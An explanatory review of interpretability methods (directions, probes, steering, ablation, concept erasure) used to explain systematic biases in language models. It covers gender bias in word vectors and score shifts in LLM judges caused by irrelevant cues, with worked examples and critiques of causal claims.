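# Explaining systematic biases in language model outputs by the geometry of internal representations

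## Output biases, hidden states and what a geometric explanation claims

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots, automatic graders and translation tools use such models, and their mistakes often go in the same direction. A model that grades essays may mark one down for a detail unrelated to its quality. A multilingual model may switch to English when it should use another language.

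Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, offers one kind of explanation for biased outputs. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, and the bias may come from where those points lie. Researchers have tried to explain gender stereotypes this way, as well as biased scores from models that grade other models' answers, agreement with a choice the user has suggested, hiring decisions, cultural defaults, the treatment of dialect, partisan slant, the tendency towards English, and uneven choices of "random" numbers. How much each explanation accounts for depends on how the researchers identified the relevant positions in the space and what happened when they changed them.

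### Systematic bias and random error

A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning has a systematic error. If it reads two kilograms too high on some days and two too low on others, the error is random. Averaging a month of readings mostly cancels the random error but leaves the systematic error unchanged.

Language models have both faults, and repeated sampling can separate them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put each test question to a model at least 30 times. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong option has a bias; a model that scatters its choices has variance. The two add up:

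error = bias² + variance

The share of error that came from variance grew as the models reasoned for longer, so a model that is often wrong on hard questions is not necessarily wrong in a particular direction. Geometric explanations could apply only to the bias term.

Hägele and colleagues also point out that a bias exists only relative to a target. On an exam question, the target is the correct answer. In text annotation, it may be human judgment, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a model whose scores are consistently higher than those of human annotators. Sometimes nobody knows the right output, and the standard is only that some detail should not affect it. A systematic output bias is therefore a consistent shift in a model's outputs, either in response to something that should not matter or away from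 a stated standard. People decide what should matter and which standard applies, and measurements inside the model cannot determine either.

### One prompt on its way through the model

Suppose a teacher has a model grade short answers, with a prompt that ends "Score from 1 to 10:". One answer happens to carry the line "Sent from my phone", and answers with that line get lower scores than the same answers without it. (The example is invented, but models that grade do show leans of this sort.)

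The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table. Each layer in turn then updates every vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

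Each layer works by addition. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, an attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector. A feed-forward block then processes that vector by itself and adds its own result. With h for the hidden state and ℓ for the number of the layer,

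h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

After the last layer comes the readout. The model rescales the final hidden state and takes its dot product with a separate vector of weights for each token in the vocabulary. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results.) This gives every possible next token a score z, its logit. A function named softmax turns logits into probabilities:

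p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only the differences between logits affect the tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "7" is one unit higher than the logit for "6", then "7" is about 2.7 times as likely. The model computes the next token's logits from the hidden state at the last position in the prompt. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the last position is also the only one that can use the whole prompt. The phone line can therefore affect the score only by changing the hidden state at that position.

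The early layers of a language model hold traces of the coming output as well as the meaning of the prompt. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted a separate translation map for each layer of eight models to predict the model's eventual next token from the hidden state. The top prediction was correct at about 20% of positions near the first layers, rising to 35% roughly a fifth of the way through the model. The ordinary readout, applied to the same early states without a translation map, recovered almost nothing. Early states can therefore contain information about the answer that the readout cannot yet use, so a state cannot be assumed to precede the answer just because it is internal.

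### Directions, clusters, curves and basins

Each hidden state at a given layer can be treated as a point in that layer's representation space. A region is any specified part of this space, and researchers on bias have used several kinds.

A direction is a vector of length one. Measuring how far hidden states lie along it gives a scale, and the region is then one end of that scale. We can also move a hidden state along the direction. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining a few directions. For example, two directions in a room span a flat plane.

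A cluster is a group of hidden states that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found that questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom, which share almost no words, have nearly the same hidden states at layer 24 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Clusters can also have internal structure. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the space of two models into as many as 32,000 clusters and gave each one a centre and a ten-dimensional subspace for the variation around it. Some clusters were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered broad themes such as films. Emotions spanned a group of neighbouring clusters, and a single direction would miss much of this structure within and across clusters.

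A manifold here is a curved line or surface on which a family of hidden states lies. Hidden states that represent quantities or cycles tend to lie on manifolds. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that a model represents its running character count, which it needs to break lines at the right width, on a one-dimensional curve that ripples through several dimensions. In the experiments of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), moving hidden states along such a curve smoothly changed the temperature descriptions and colour names that the model produced.

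Unlike these shapes, which describe where hidden states lie, a basin describes what later layers do to them. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, sent circles of points through a stack of layers and measured how far apart neighbouring points came out. The layers squeezed neighbours together around the hidden states of real text and pulled them apart at a barrier between one such state and another. A basin is the area where neighbours are squeezed together. The layers mostly cancel small changes to a state inside a basin, but a change that pushes the state across the barrier can make it end up somewhere else.

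### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on bias looks for directions in a model's internal representations. This approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions. The oldest evidence comes from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matches the difference between "man" and "woman".

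*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to expect this. It analyses a simplified mathematical model in which every token is a set of yes-or-no concepts, and proves that, under stated conditions, learning to predict the next token makes the vector changes for any one concept parallel. For example, changing only a word's gender moves the vector in the same direction whichever word it is.

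Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, have reservations about how researchers use the hypothesis. The strong version, that all features are directions, is false, since language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that only some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features that are not. The proofs, including that of Jiang and colleagues, concern only the last layer, whereas experimenters usually get their best results in the middle layers, and nobody has explained the mismatch. The choice of feature also matters. In a small network trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier distinguished black discs from white with 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99%. So the hypothesis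 does not guarantee that a given bias has its own direction, which must be established separately for each model, layer, feature and set of texts.

### How to find a direction and use it

The commonest recipe starts from contrast pairs, prompts that differ only in the feature under study: the same answers with and without the phone line. Run both sets through the model, collect the hidden states at one layer, average each group and subtract. This is the difference in means:

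d = (average of h with the feature) − (average of h without it)

Dividing d by its own length ‖d‖ gives a direction v of length one. The projection of a hidden state h onto v is the dot product h·v, a single number for how far along v the state lies. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, with a strength α that the researcher chooses:

h' = h + αv

Ablation removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along the direction:

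h' = h − (h·v)v

To illustrate this in two dimensions, suppose the hidden states are (5, 5) and (7, 3) with the phone line, and (2, 1) and (4, −1) without it.

- The group averages are (6, 4) and (3, 0), so d = (3, 4).
- The length of d is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8).
- The projections with the phone line are 7.0 and 6.6; without it they are 2.0 and 1.6.
- A new hidden state h = (4, 2) has projection 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0, between the two groups.
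- Steering h with α = 2 gives (4, 2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.2, 3.6), whose projection is 6.0, close to the phone-line group.
- Ablating v from h gives (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), whose projection is 0.

The last line hides a trap. Zero sounds neutral, but the states without the phone line average 1.8 along v, so ablation has pushed h past the group it was meant to resemble. A more general formula, which appears in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) with an extra constant for the origin, resets the projection to any chosen value a:

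h' = h + (a − h·v)v

With a = 0, this is ablation. With a = 1.8, it moves h to (2.68, 0.24), where its component along the direction equals that of the average answer with no phone line.

Steering strengths are also hard to interpret without knowing how the vector was scaled. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a well-known study of refusals added the difference vector at its full length but scaled it to length one before removing it. In the example above, adding the vector once would mean a push of 5 under the first convention and 1 under the second.

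Researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states. A property that a probe can read is called decodable. A probe's weights also define a direction, but it often differs from the difference in means because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, training chooses the weights to separate the examples, not specifically their averages. For the four points above, the direction that best separates the groups is about (0.71, 0.71), and the two members of each group have the same position along it.

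Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The probes in *ChainSearch* (2026) predicted from hidden states whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer, and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning.

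Patching replaces hidden states in one run of the model with those from another. If the prompt with the phone line gets its higher score back when one of its hidden states is replaced with the corresponding state from the prompt without the line, then the line's effect on the score passed through that point in the model.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large set, each with its own direction. The features come without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to, which can be hard. In the comparison by Shafran and colleagues, on average 75% of the features active on a text had no direct interpretation from the context.

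### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose researchers have found a direction v and want to connect it with the marks lost to the phone line. The weakest claim they can make is that v correlates with the bias, meaning that hidden states lie further along v when the score is low. A gap between average projections or a probe with a high AUROC is enough to support this. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place such evidence on the bottom rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, and insist that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. For example, answers typed on phones may be shorter, and length may affect both the hidden state and the score. Then v would predict low scores without helping to cause them.

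*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), whose slogan is "Decodability is not use", gives an experimental example of this problem. A cue in the prompt changed the models' decisions, and the experimenters could locate and recover structure related to the cue. But across the three models in the main analysis, no method produced evidence of the models' sensitivity to the cue that survived that method's control.

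Testing the stronger claim that the region causes the bias requires an intervention, which means changing the hidden states along v, leaving the rest of the run alone, and seeing whether the scores move. If adding v to ordinary answers (steering) lowers their scores, a push along v is sufficient for the effect. If removing v from answers with the phone line (ablation) restores their scores, the effect depended on v, at least in those prompts. Either result needs a comparison with equally large changes in random directions, since a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output. Steering has further limits as evidence about how the model normally works. Ablation is limited too, and *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) observes that damage after removal does not identify what information the missing part carried.

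The strongest claim, that the region accounts for most of the bias, requires a number. Suppose the phone line lowers an answer's score by 0.8 points on average, and ablating v reduces that drop to 0.2. Then v accounts for three quarters of the bias on those prompts, provided the model can still grade answers. An ablation that damages the model so badly that every answer gets a 5 would also remove the gap. Even if v accounts for a large share of the bias, removing some other region might reduce it just as much. Joshi and colleagues warn that a successful ablation shows the effect of that ablation but doesn't yet single out one location as responsible. For finer distinctions, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on six levels, from mere presence in the hidden states to an explanation of the network's computation.

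### The risk of describing the outputs twice

The main difficulty with all of these claims is how the examples that define the region were sorted. The phone-line direction came from sorting inputs, and outside data can also be used to sort examples. But researchers often sort by the model's own outputs, separating low-scored answers from high-scored ones. The difference in means then captures whatever separates the two outputs, and close to the readout something always will (at the readout itself this is provable), so the vector may only restate the low scores it is meant to explain. Steering does not reveal this circularity, because a push along such a vector directly raises the logits of low scores. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found an example in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. Their main test model, a small Llama, had to judge whether one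 statement follows from another or contradicts it, and it failed to recognise any of 4,957 contradictions. They built a late-layer direction from the model's successes and failures, and steering along it on the contradiction problems alone raised accuracy there to 100%. The direction represented the word "contradiction" and had little to do with recognising one, because success and failure had coincided almost perfectly with which of the two labels the model printed. When Yuan and Vlachos applied the same steering to problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now reported contradictions where there were none.

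## Gender stereotypes in word vectors: the first bias subspace

Researchers first looked for bias in representation space by studying word vectors, before large language models existed. A program such as word2vec processes a large body of text and assigns each word a single vector, which stays the same in every sentence. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the difference between "man" and "woman" roughly matches the difference between "king" and "queen", and also the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They mainly used 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News articles.

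### From word pairs to a gender direction

A single word pair, such as she–he, is a noisy measure of gender because words have other uses, like "man" in "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. Their method has four steps.

1. Subtract one vector from the other in each pair, which gives ten difference vectors.
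2. Apply principal component analysis to the differences. This finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The leading component is the gender direction, g.
3. Neutralise every word that should have no gender, such as "nurse", by removing its part along g and rescaling the result to length one: w' = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.
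4. Equalise pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally far from both.

The third step is ablation, applied to a stored list of word vectors instead of a running model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that g explained most of the variance in the ten differences, whereas for ten random vectors the variance explained by each successive component fell only gradually. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, repeated the analysis on three sets of word vectors and found that the first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. These are shares of the variation between paired words. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) reports that gender explains 0.57% of the variance across the whole set of Google News vectors.

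The researchers chose the word pairs for their dictionary meanings and included no occupations, so the direction did not depend on the stereotypes it was meant to explain. Even so, occupations' positions along the she–he difference had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped those occupations are.

To test the removal, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 word pairs that best fitted the pattern "she is to x as he is to y" and showed each to ten crowd workers. A majority of the workers judged 19% of the pairs stereotyped before the removal and 6% after it. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

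Part of this success follows from arithmetic. Once "she" and "he" are equalised, their difference lies entirely along g. Neutralised words have no component along g, so the difference between any two of them has a dot product of zero with she − he, and the pair can no longer score as an analogy. Because the test relied on the same direction that the method had removed, it could not show whether gender stereotypes remained elsewhere in the vectors.

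### What the removal left behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 words with the strongest male lean in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female lean, then clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the words' original lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25% before debiasing. A rival method, which trained new vectors to confine gender to one coordinate, did little better, since clustering still recovered the lean with 85.6% accuracy and the classifier with 96.53%.

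The reason is that a word's neighbours depend on all 300 dimensions. The similarity of two word vectors of length one is their dot product, which splits into a part along g and everything else:

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + (the rest)

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that occupations had an average component of 0.08 along the gender direction g. For two occupations that lean this much in the same direction, g contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity. Two words needed a similarity of at least 0.5 to count as an analogy in their test, so removing 0.0064 makes almost no difference. "Nurse" moves to the midpoint between "he" and "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which have moved with it. Gonen and Goldberg measured this by counting the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours. The correlation between this count and the word's original lean was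 0.741 before the removal and 0.686 after it.

It is harder to settle how much of the surviving structure should count as bias. The words with the strongest male lean included "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman", which would cluster together in any good set of vectors because they are about sport. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) raise a similar worry about the neighbour count, that "chemist" may score as male only because it is near other scientific words that once leaned male. But a program that sorts CVs could use these topical groups to favour men without using the gender direction, which was the practical danger that concerned Gonen and Goldberg.

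The re-study by Kresin and colleagues supports the distinction. Removing the first component reduced the average projection of neutral words onto the gender direction to nearly zero in all three sets of vectors. Another measure, which compares how close groups of words are to male and female terms, changed slowly and sometimes rose as the researchers removed more components. Each further removal distorted the space and changed more of the words' neighbours.

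### Erasure with a guarantee

Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the hand-picked pairs with a learning procedure called iterative nullspace projection. (A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero.) They trained a linear classifier to separate male-leaning from female-leaning words, removed the direction it used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to chance (49.3%). Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten differences between gendered word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%.

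The result did not extend to all nonlinear classifiers. The type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used now performed at chance, but a small neural network still recovered the lean with 85.0% accuracy. For professions, the correlation between original lean and the lean of the neighbours also stayed high, falling from 0.852 to 0.734.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the gender subspace spans dozens to hundreds of directions, but later work undermines that count. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the difference in means between the two groups. This single projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method did, and it changed the words' neighbours less.

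Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why removing one direction can be enough. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If two groups have the same average vector, their average scores are equal too, and under the usual training objectives the classifier can do no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, the average vectors must be equal. The iterative method needs many rounds because a classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference in means. Removing the weights' direction therefore leaves a gap between the averages that the next classifier can use. As a result, the number of directions a method removes is a poor guide to how many the attribute occupies.

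Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for an attribute with two values, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. Because the formula subtracts μ first, it moves both groups to the overall average and avoids the overshoot that ablation to zero can cause.

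The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one group consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average (0, 0), so training a linear classifier on them achieves nothing. Yet multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every point in the first group and −1 for every point in the second. A language model's layers are nonlinear and could use this pattern. Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers only average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score may still rank one group above the other, so its AUROC need not fall to 0.5.

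Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, nevertheless designed a gradual method against nonlinear classifiers and tracked how much useful information was lost as it ran. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee from a model that learns to reconstruct each vector from the attribute and a part statistically independent of the attribute.

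Erasure can also reduce a bias in decisions without eliminating it. Belrose and colleagues used BERT, an early language model from Google, to turn short biographies into vectors, and a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between men and women, averaged over professions. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is a limitation that Ravfogel and colleagues had described. Even if gender can't be read across all biographies together, it may still be readable within a single profession, such as nursing.

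### From word vectors to current models

Language models give a word a different vector in every context, which makes a gender direction harder to find. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) found two gender components in ELMo, an early model of this kind. One separated male from female contexts, and the other separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations.

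An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, applied the 2016 method to four open models, averaging the vectors of each gendered word over thousands of sentences. The first component explained 32 to 42% of the variance. In Llama 3.1 8B, a first name's position along this direction predicted the name's usual gender with 75.2% accuracy, almost the same as the full vector (75.5%). The researchers then gave the models biographies with different first names inserted and asked for the person's profession. The models tended to show gender bias in the professions where a name's position along the direction predicted their answers (correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral 7B). But the direction missed the biases for "nurse" and "journalist" and indicated biases for "physician" and "accountant" that the outputs did not show.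 An and colleagues did not intervene on the direction, so their results show only a correlation.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, combined probes with patching to study how the phrasing of users' requests affects responses. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we", which linguists have found to be more common among women. The other was more direct, a style more common among men. Responses to the first version tended to use plainer language, and those from GPT-4 were also less formal. Adding a male or female name for the sign-off had no significant effect, although other researchers have found that first names affect models' hiring decisions.

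Van Koevering and Field used Llama 3.2 3B for the internal analysis. A linear probe distinguished the two styles with 96.2% accuracy after the first layer and 98.8% at layer 5. The gender of the sign-off name was also most decodable at layer 5, with 71.7% accuracy, even though the name did not affect the responses. Phrasing and names both peak at this layer, so the researchers suggest that the two share a mechanism. But a layer can contain many unrelated directions, and the researchers describe these two as largely orthogonal.

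In the patching experiment, they ran the model on the hedged version of a request and replaced one layer's activations with those from the direct version. They measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The effect was largest in the early layers, averaging 6.57 at layer 0 and falling to 5.44 by layer 22. They concluded that the early layers contribute most to the effect of phrasing.

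The experiment does not support that conclusion. Later layers receive the prompt only through the hidden states of the layer before them, so replacing all of those states amounts to replacing the prompt. Early in the model, where the states are still close to the words themselves, any two prompts with different wording would produce a large effect, whether or not the difference had anything to do with gender. A complete replacement would give the same divergence at every layer, and the measured results are close to that. The divergence at layer 22 is only 17% below that at layer 0, while the divergences for individual prompts at the early layers had a standard deviation of about 3.5. The measure also counts any change in the next token, not just a shift towards more formal or complex language.

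A better test would compare these results with the effect of patching between two versions of a request in the same style. Only the additional effect of changing the style could then count as evidence about gendered phrasing. Van Koevering and Field report no such control. Patching has other limits as causal evidence, but this control alone could change which layers appear important.

The early probes' high accuracy does not show how much a model uses the information they detect. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasing it from layer 11 harmed the model's word predictions most, although probes identified parts of speech most accurately in earlier layers.

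Van Koevering and Field also steered the model along a direction from layer 5. Moderate steering towards the hedged style made the output more hesitant, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", while equal steering the other way produced formatting errors and stray place names. Doubling the strength either way reduced the output to repeated words. They did not test whether removing the direction would make the model's responses to hedged requests as formal as its other responses.

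## Language models as judges: score shifts caused by irrelevant cues

Developers often have one language model grade the answers of others. They use these grades to rank models on benchmarks and as rewards in training, so a consistent error in the judge can pass into the models it grades. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these errors in the judges' hidden states. They also tested whether shifting hidden states along a direction would create the bias and shifting them the opposite way would undo it, a test missing from the research on gendered phrasing.

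### Seven cues and their effect on scores

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects from school mathematics to biomedicine and social reasoning, and collected 4,500 answers from six models. For each of seven kinds of cue, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer. Seven judges scored the original and altered answers from 1 to 10. The main prompt reserved scores of 7 and above for exceptional answers, which left room for scores to rise.

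The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change in score | Unfavourable version | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Most reviewers liked the answer | −0.46 | Most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | An LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | A known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | A plausible reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
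| Length | Slightly longer wording | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Raw AI output, unreviewed | −0.57 |
| Source | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

On the held-out test questions, unfavourable cues lowered Llama's scores by 0.85 points on average, and favourable cues raised them by 0.24. The 0.24 average excludes the two favourable cues that lowered scores. Over the full set of questions, all seven favourable cues raised scores by an average of only 0.07, while the unfavourable cues in the table lowered them by an average of 0.70. For every judge, unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable cues raised them. Qwen3 14B had the largest average penalty, 0.94 points, and GPT-4.1 the smallest, 0.36.

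These shifts are biases only if the cues should not affect the score, and a note that most reviewers disliked an answer could be evidence of its quality. Xu and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to compare the original and altered versions for six of the seven cues. The average ratings were all within 0.06 of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. But for most cues the students could see that the answer itself was the same in both versions, while the judge scored each version alone. The paper's prompt templates also have a slot for the answer but none for the question, so the judge may have had little other evidence. A person grading under those conditions might also use the note.

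### Finding the displaced region

For the internal analysis, Xu and colleagues used three judges with public weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer, just before the judge produced a score. Most of their detailed results are for Llama, which has 32 layers.

At layer 25, the answers without cues formed a tight cluster on a two-dimensional map of the distances between hidden states. Most cued answers lay far from this cluster, whether the cue was favourable or not. To measure the shift, the researchers subtracted the hidden state of each original answer from that of its altered version:

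Δh = h(with cue) − h(without cue)

They kept only the pairs in which the score moved at least two points the expected way. From these pairs they estimated a direction for each cue, using six methods from two families.

- Three estimators summarise the displacement vectors Δh. One takes their average, another their geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which outliers affect less), and the third their first principal component.
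- Three estimators are linear classifiers, trained to separate uncued states from cued ones. The direction is the one at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. For the cued group, the researchers used only cases that had lost at least two points and lay further from the centre of the uncued cluster than 90% of uncued states did.

They compared the resulting directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosines were at least 0.91 within each family and between 0.55 and 0.65 across families.

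High agreement within a family is unsurprising because its three members process the same examples in similar ways, so the cross-family figures are more informative. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so at 0.6 the families clearly share something. But the angle between their directions is still 53 degrees. Moving a state one unit along the first direction moves it 0.6 units along the second and 0.8 units perpendicular to it. Xu and colleagues overstate the match when they describe the two families as converging on a common axis.

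The displacements also vary too much for one direction to describe them. At layer 25, the first principal component explained 39 to 47% of their variance, depending on the cue, and the first five explained 84 to 89%. The researchers conclude that each cue has a subspace of three to five dimensions, and that "the bias direction" is shorthand for its main axis. After aligning the representation spaces of the three judges, they found that the directions for the same cue were partly similar across models, with cosines of 0.47 to 0.62.

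### Steering scores down and back up

Xu and colleagues created the bias by steering answers without a cue along that cue's direction. They searched for the strongest steering that still produced a valid score at least 93% of the time and kept the answers in roughly their original order. They measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points scores must move to turn one distribution into another.

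They also ran two controls at the same layer and strength. The first replaced the cue's direction with random directions, and the second replaced it with the directions of different cues.

| Unfavourable cue | Cue written in the text | The cue's own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
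| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random directions had little effect, so the size of the intervention does not explain the result. But Xu and colleagues point out that a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to whatever the readout uses to produce scores, so this control cannot show whether the cue's direction represents the cue or just a low score.

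The swapped directions had roughly 40 to 45% of the effect of the cue's own direction. If every direction represented only "low score", swapping them should make no difference, and if the cues had nothing in common, a swapped direction should have no more effect than a random one. Xu and colleagues infer that the directions share a component and that each also has a part specific to its cue. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven for citations because the figure for the cue's own direction comes from a different estimator and layer than the figure for the swapped ones.

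Most of the largest effects came from steering at layer 31, the last before the readout, where a vector built from lowered scores would be expected to lower scores. The results from earlier layers are better evidence because later layers still had to process the change. Steering at layer 15, halfway through the model, along the direction for majority disapproval moved scores by 1.74 points, slightly more than the written note did.

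To undo the bias, the researchers subtracted the direction from cued answers that had lost at least two points. This removed 62% of the distance from the original scores for citations, 61% for majority opinion and 52% for revision. When they estimated the direction on four fifths of these answers and tested it on the rest, the figures were 54%, 51% and 45%. The correction worked best between layers 24 and 29, so the model still did some processing after it.

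For comparison with steering, Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers to remove the cue, which removed only 9 to 15% of the distance. Steering looks better against this method than it would against simply deleting an added note, which restores the original text and score. They reply that in practice nobody would know which text had been added.

### A direction for bias or for judgement in general

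A judge must represent an answer's quality to grade it, so lowering that estimate could lower the score without involving any bias. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found evidence of a general judgement signal of this kind. They began with a different inconsistency, in which Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

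Feldhus and colleagues used patching and related methods to trace the connections that affect ratings in five models. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between a high and a low rating. Many of the important components in the middle and late layers were the same for number ratings and yes-or-no answers, but others, mostly near the end of the model, affected only one format. They also found a single direction for judgement in the shared components. In the lake example, steering along it raised the rating from 3 to 4.

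Xu and colleagues did not compare their cue directions with a direction built from good and bad answers that contained no cues. They could have measured its cosine with the cue directions and its effect on scores. The swapped directions are only a partial substitute, because they all came from cued answers with lowered scores.

A bias may also arise after the judge has computed a reasonable assessment. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had a Gemma 3 and a Qwen 3.5 model score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They then trained probes to predict experts' ratings from a few dozen sparse autoencoder features of a late layer's hidden states. Because the labels came from people, the probes could not simply reproduce the judges' own scores.

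The probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' scores did in seven of eight cases. The largest gap was for fluency, where Gemma's scores had an agreement of −0.42 with the experts and the probe's had 0.56. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement. The gap may be partly due to an irrelevant cue, since the summaries were entirely in lower case and the scoring instructions asked for text without formatting problems.

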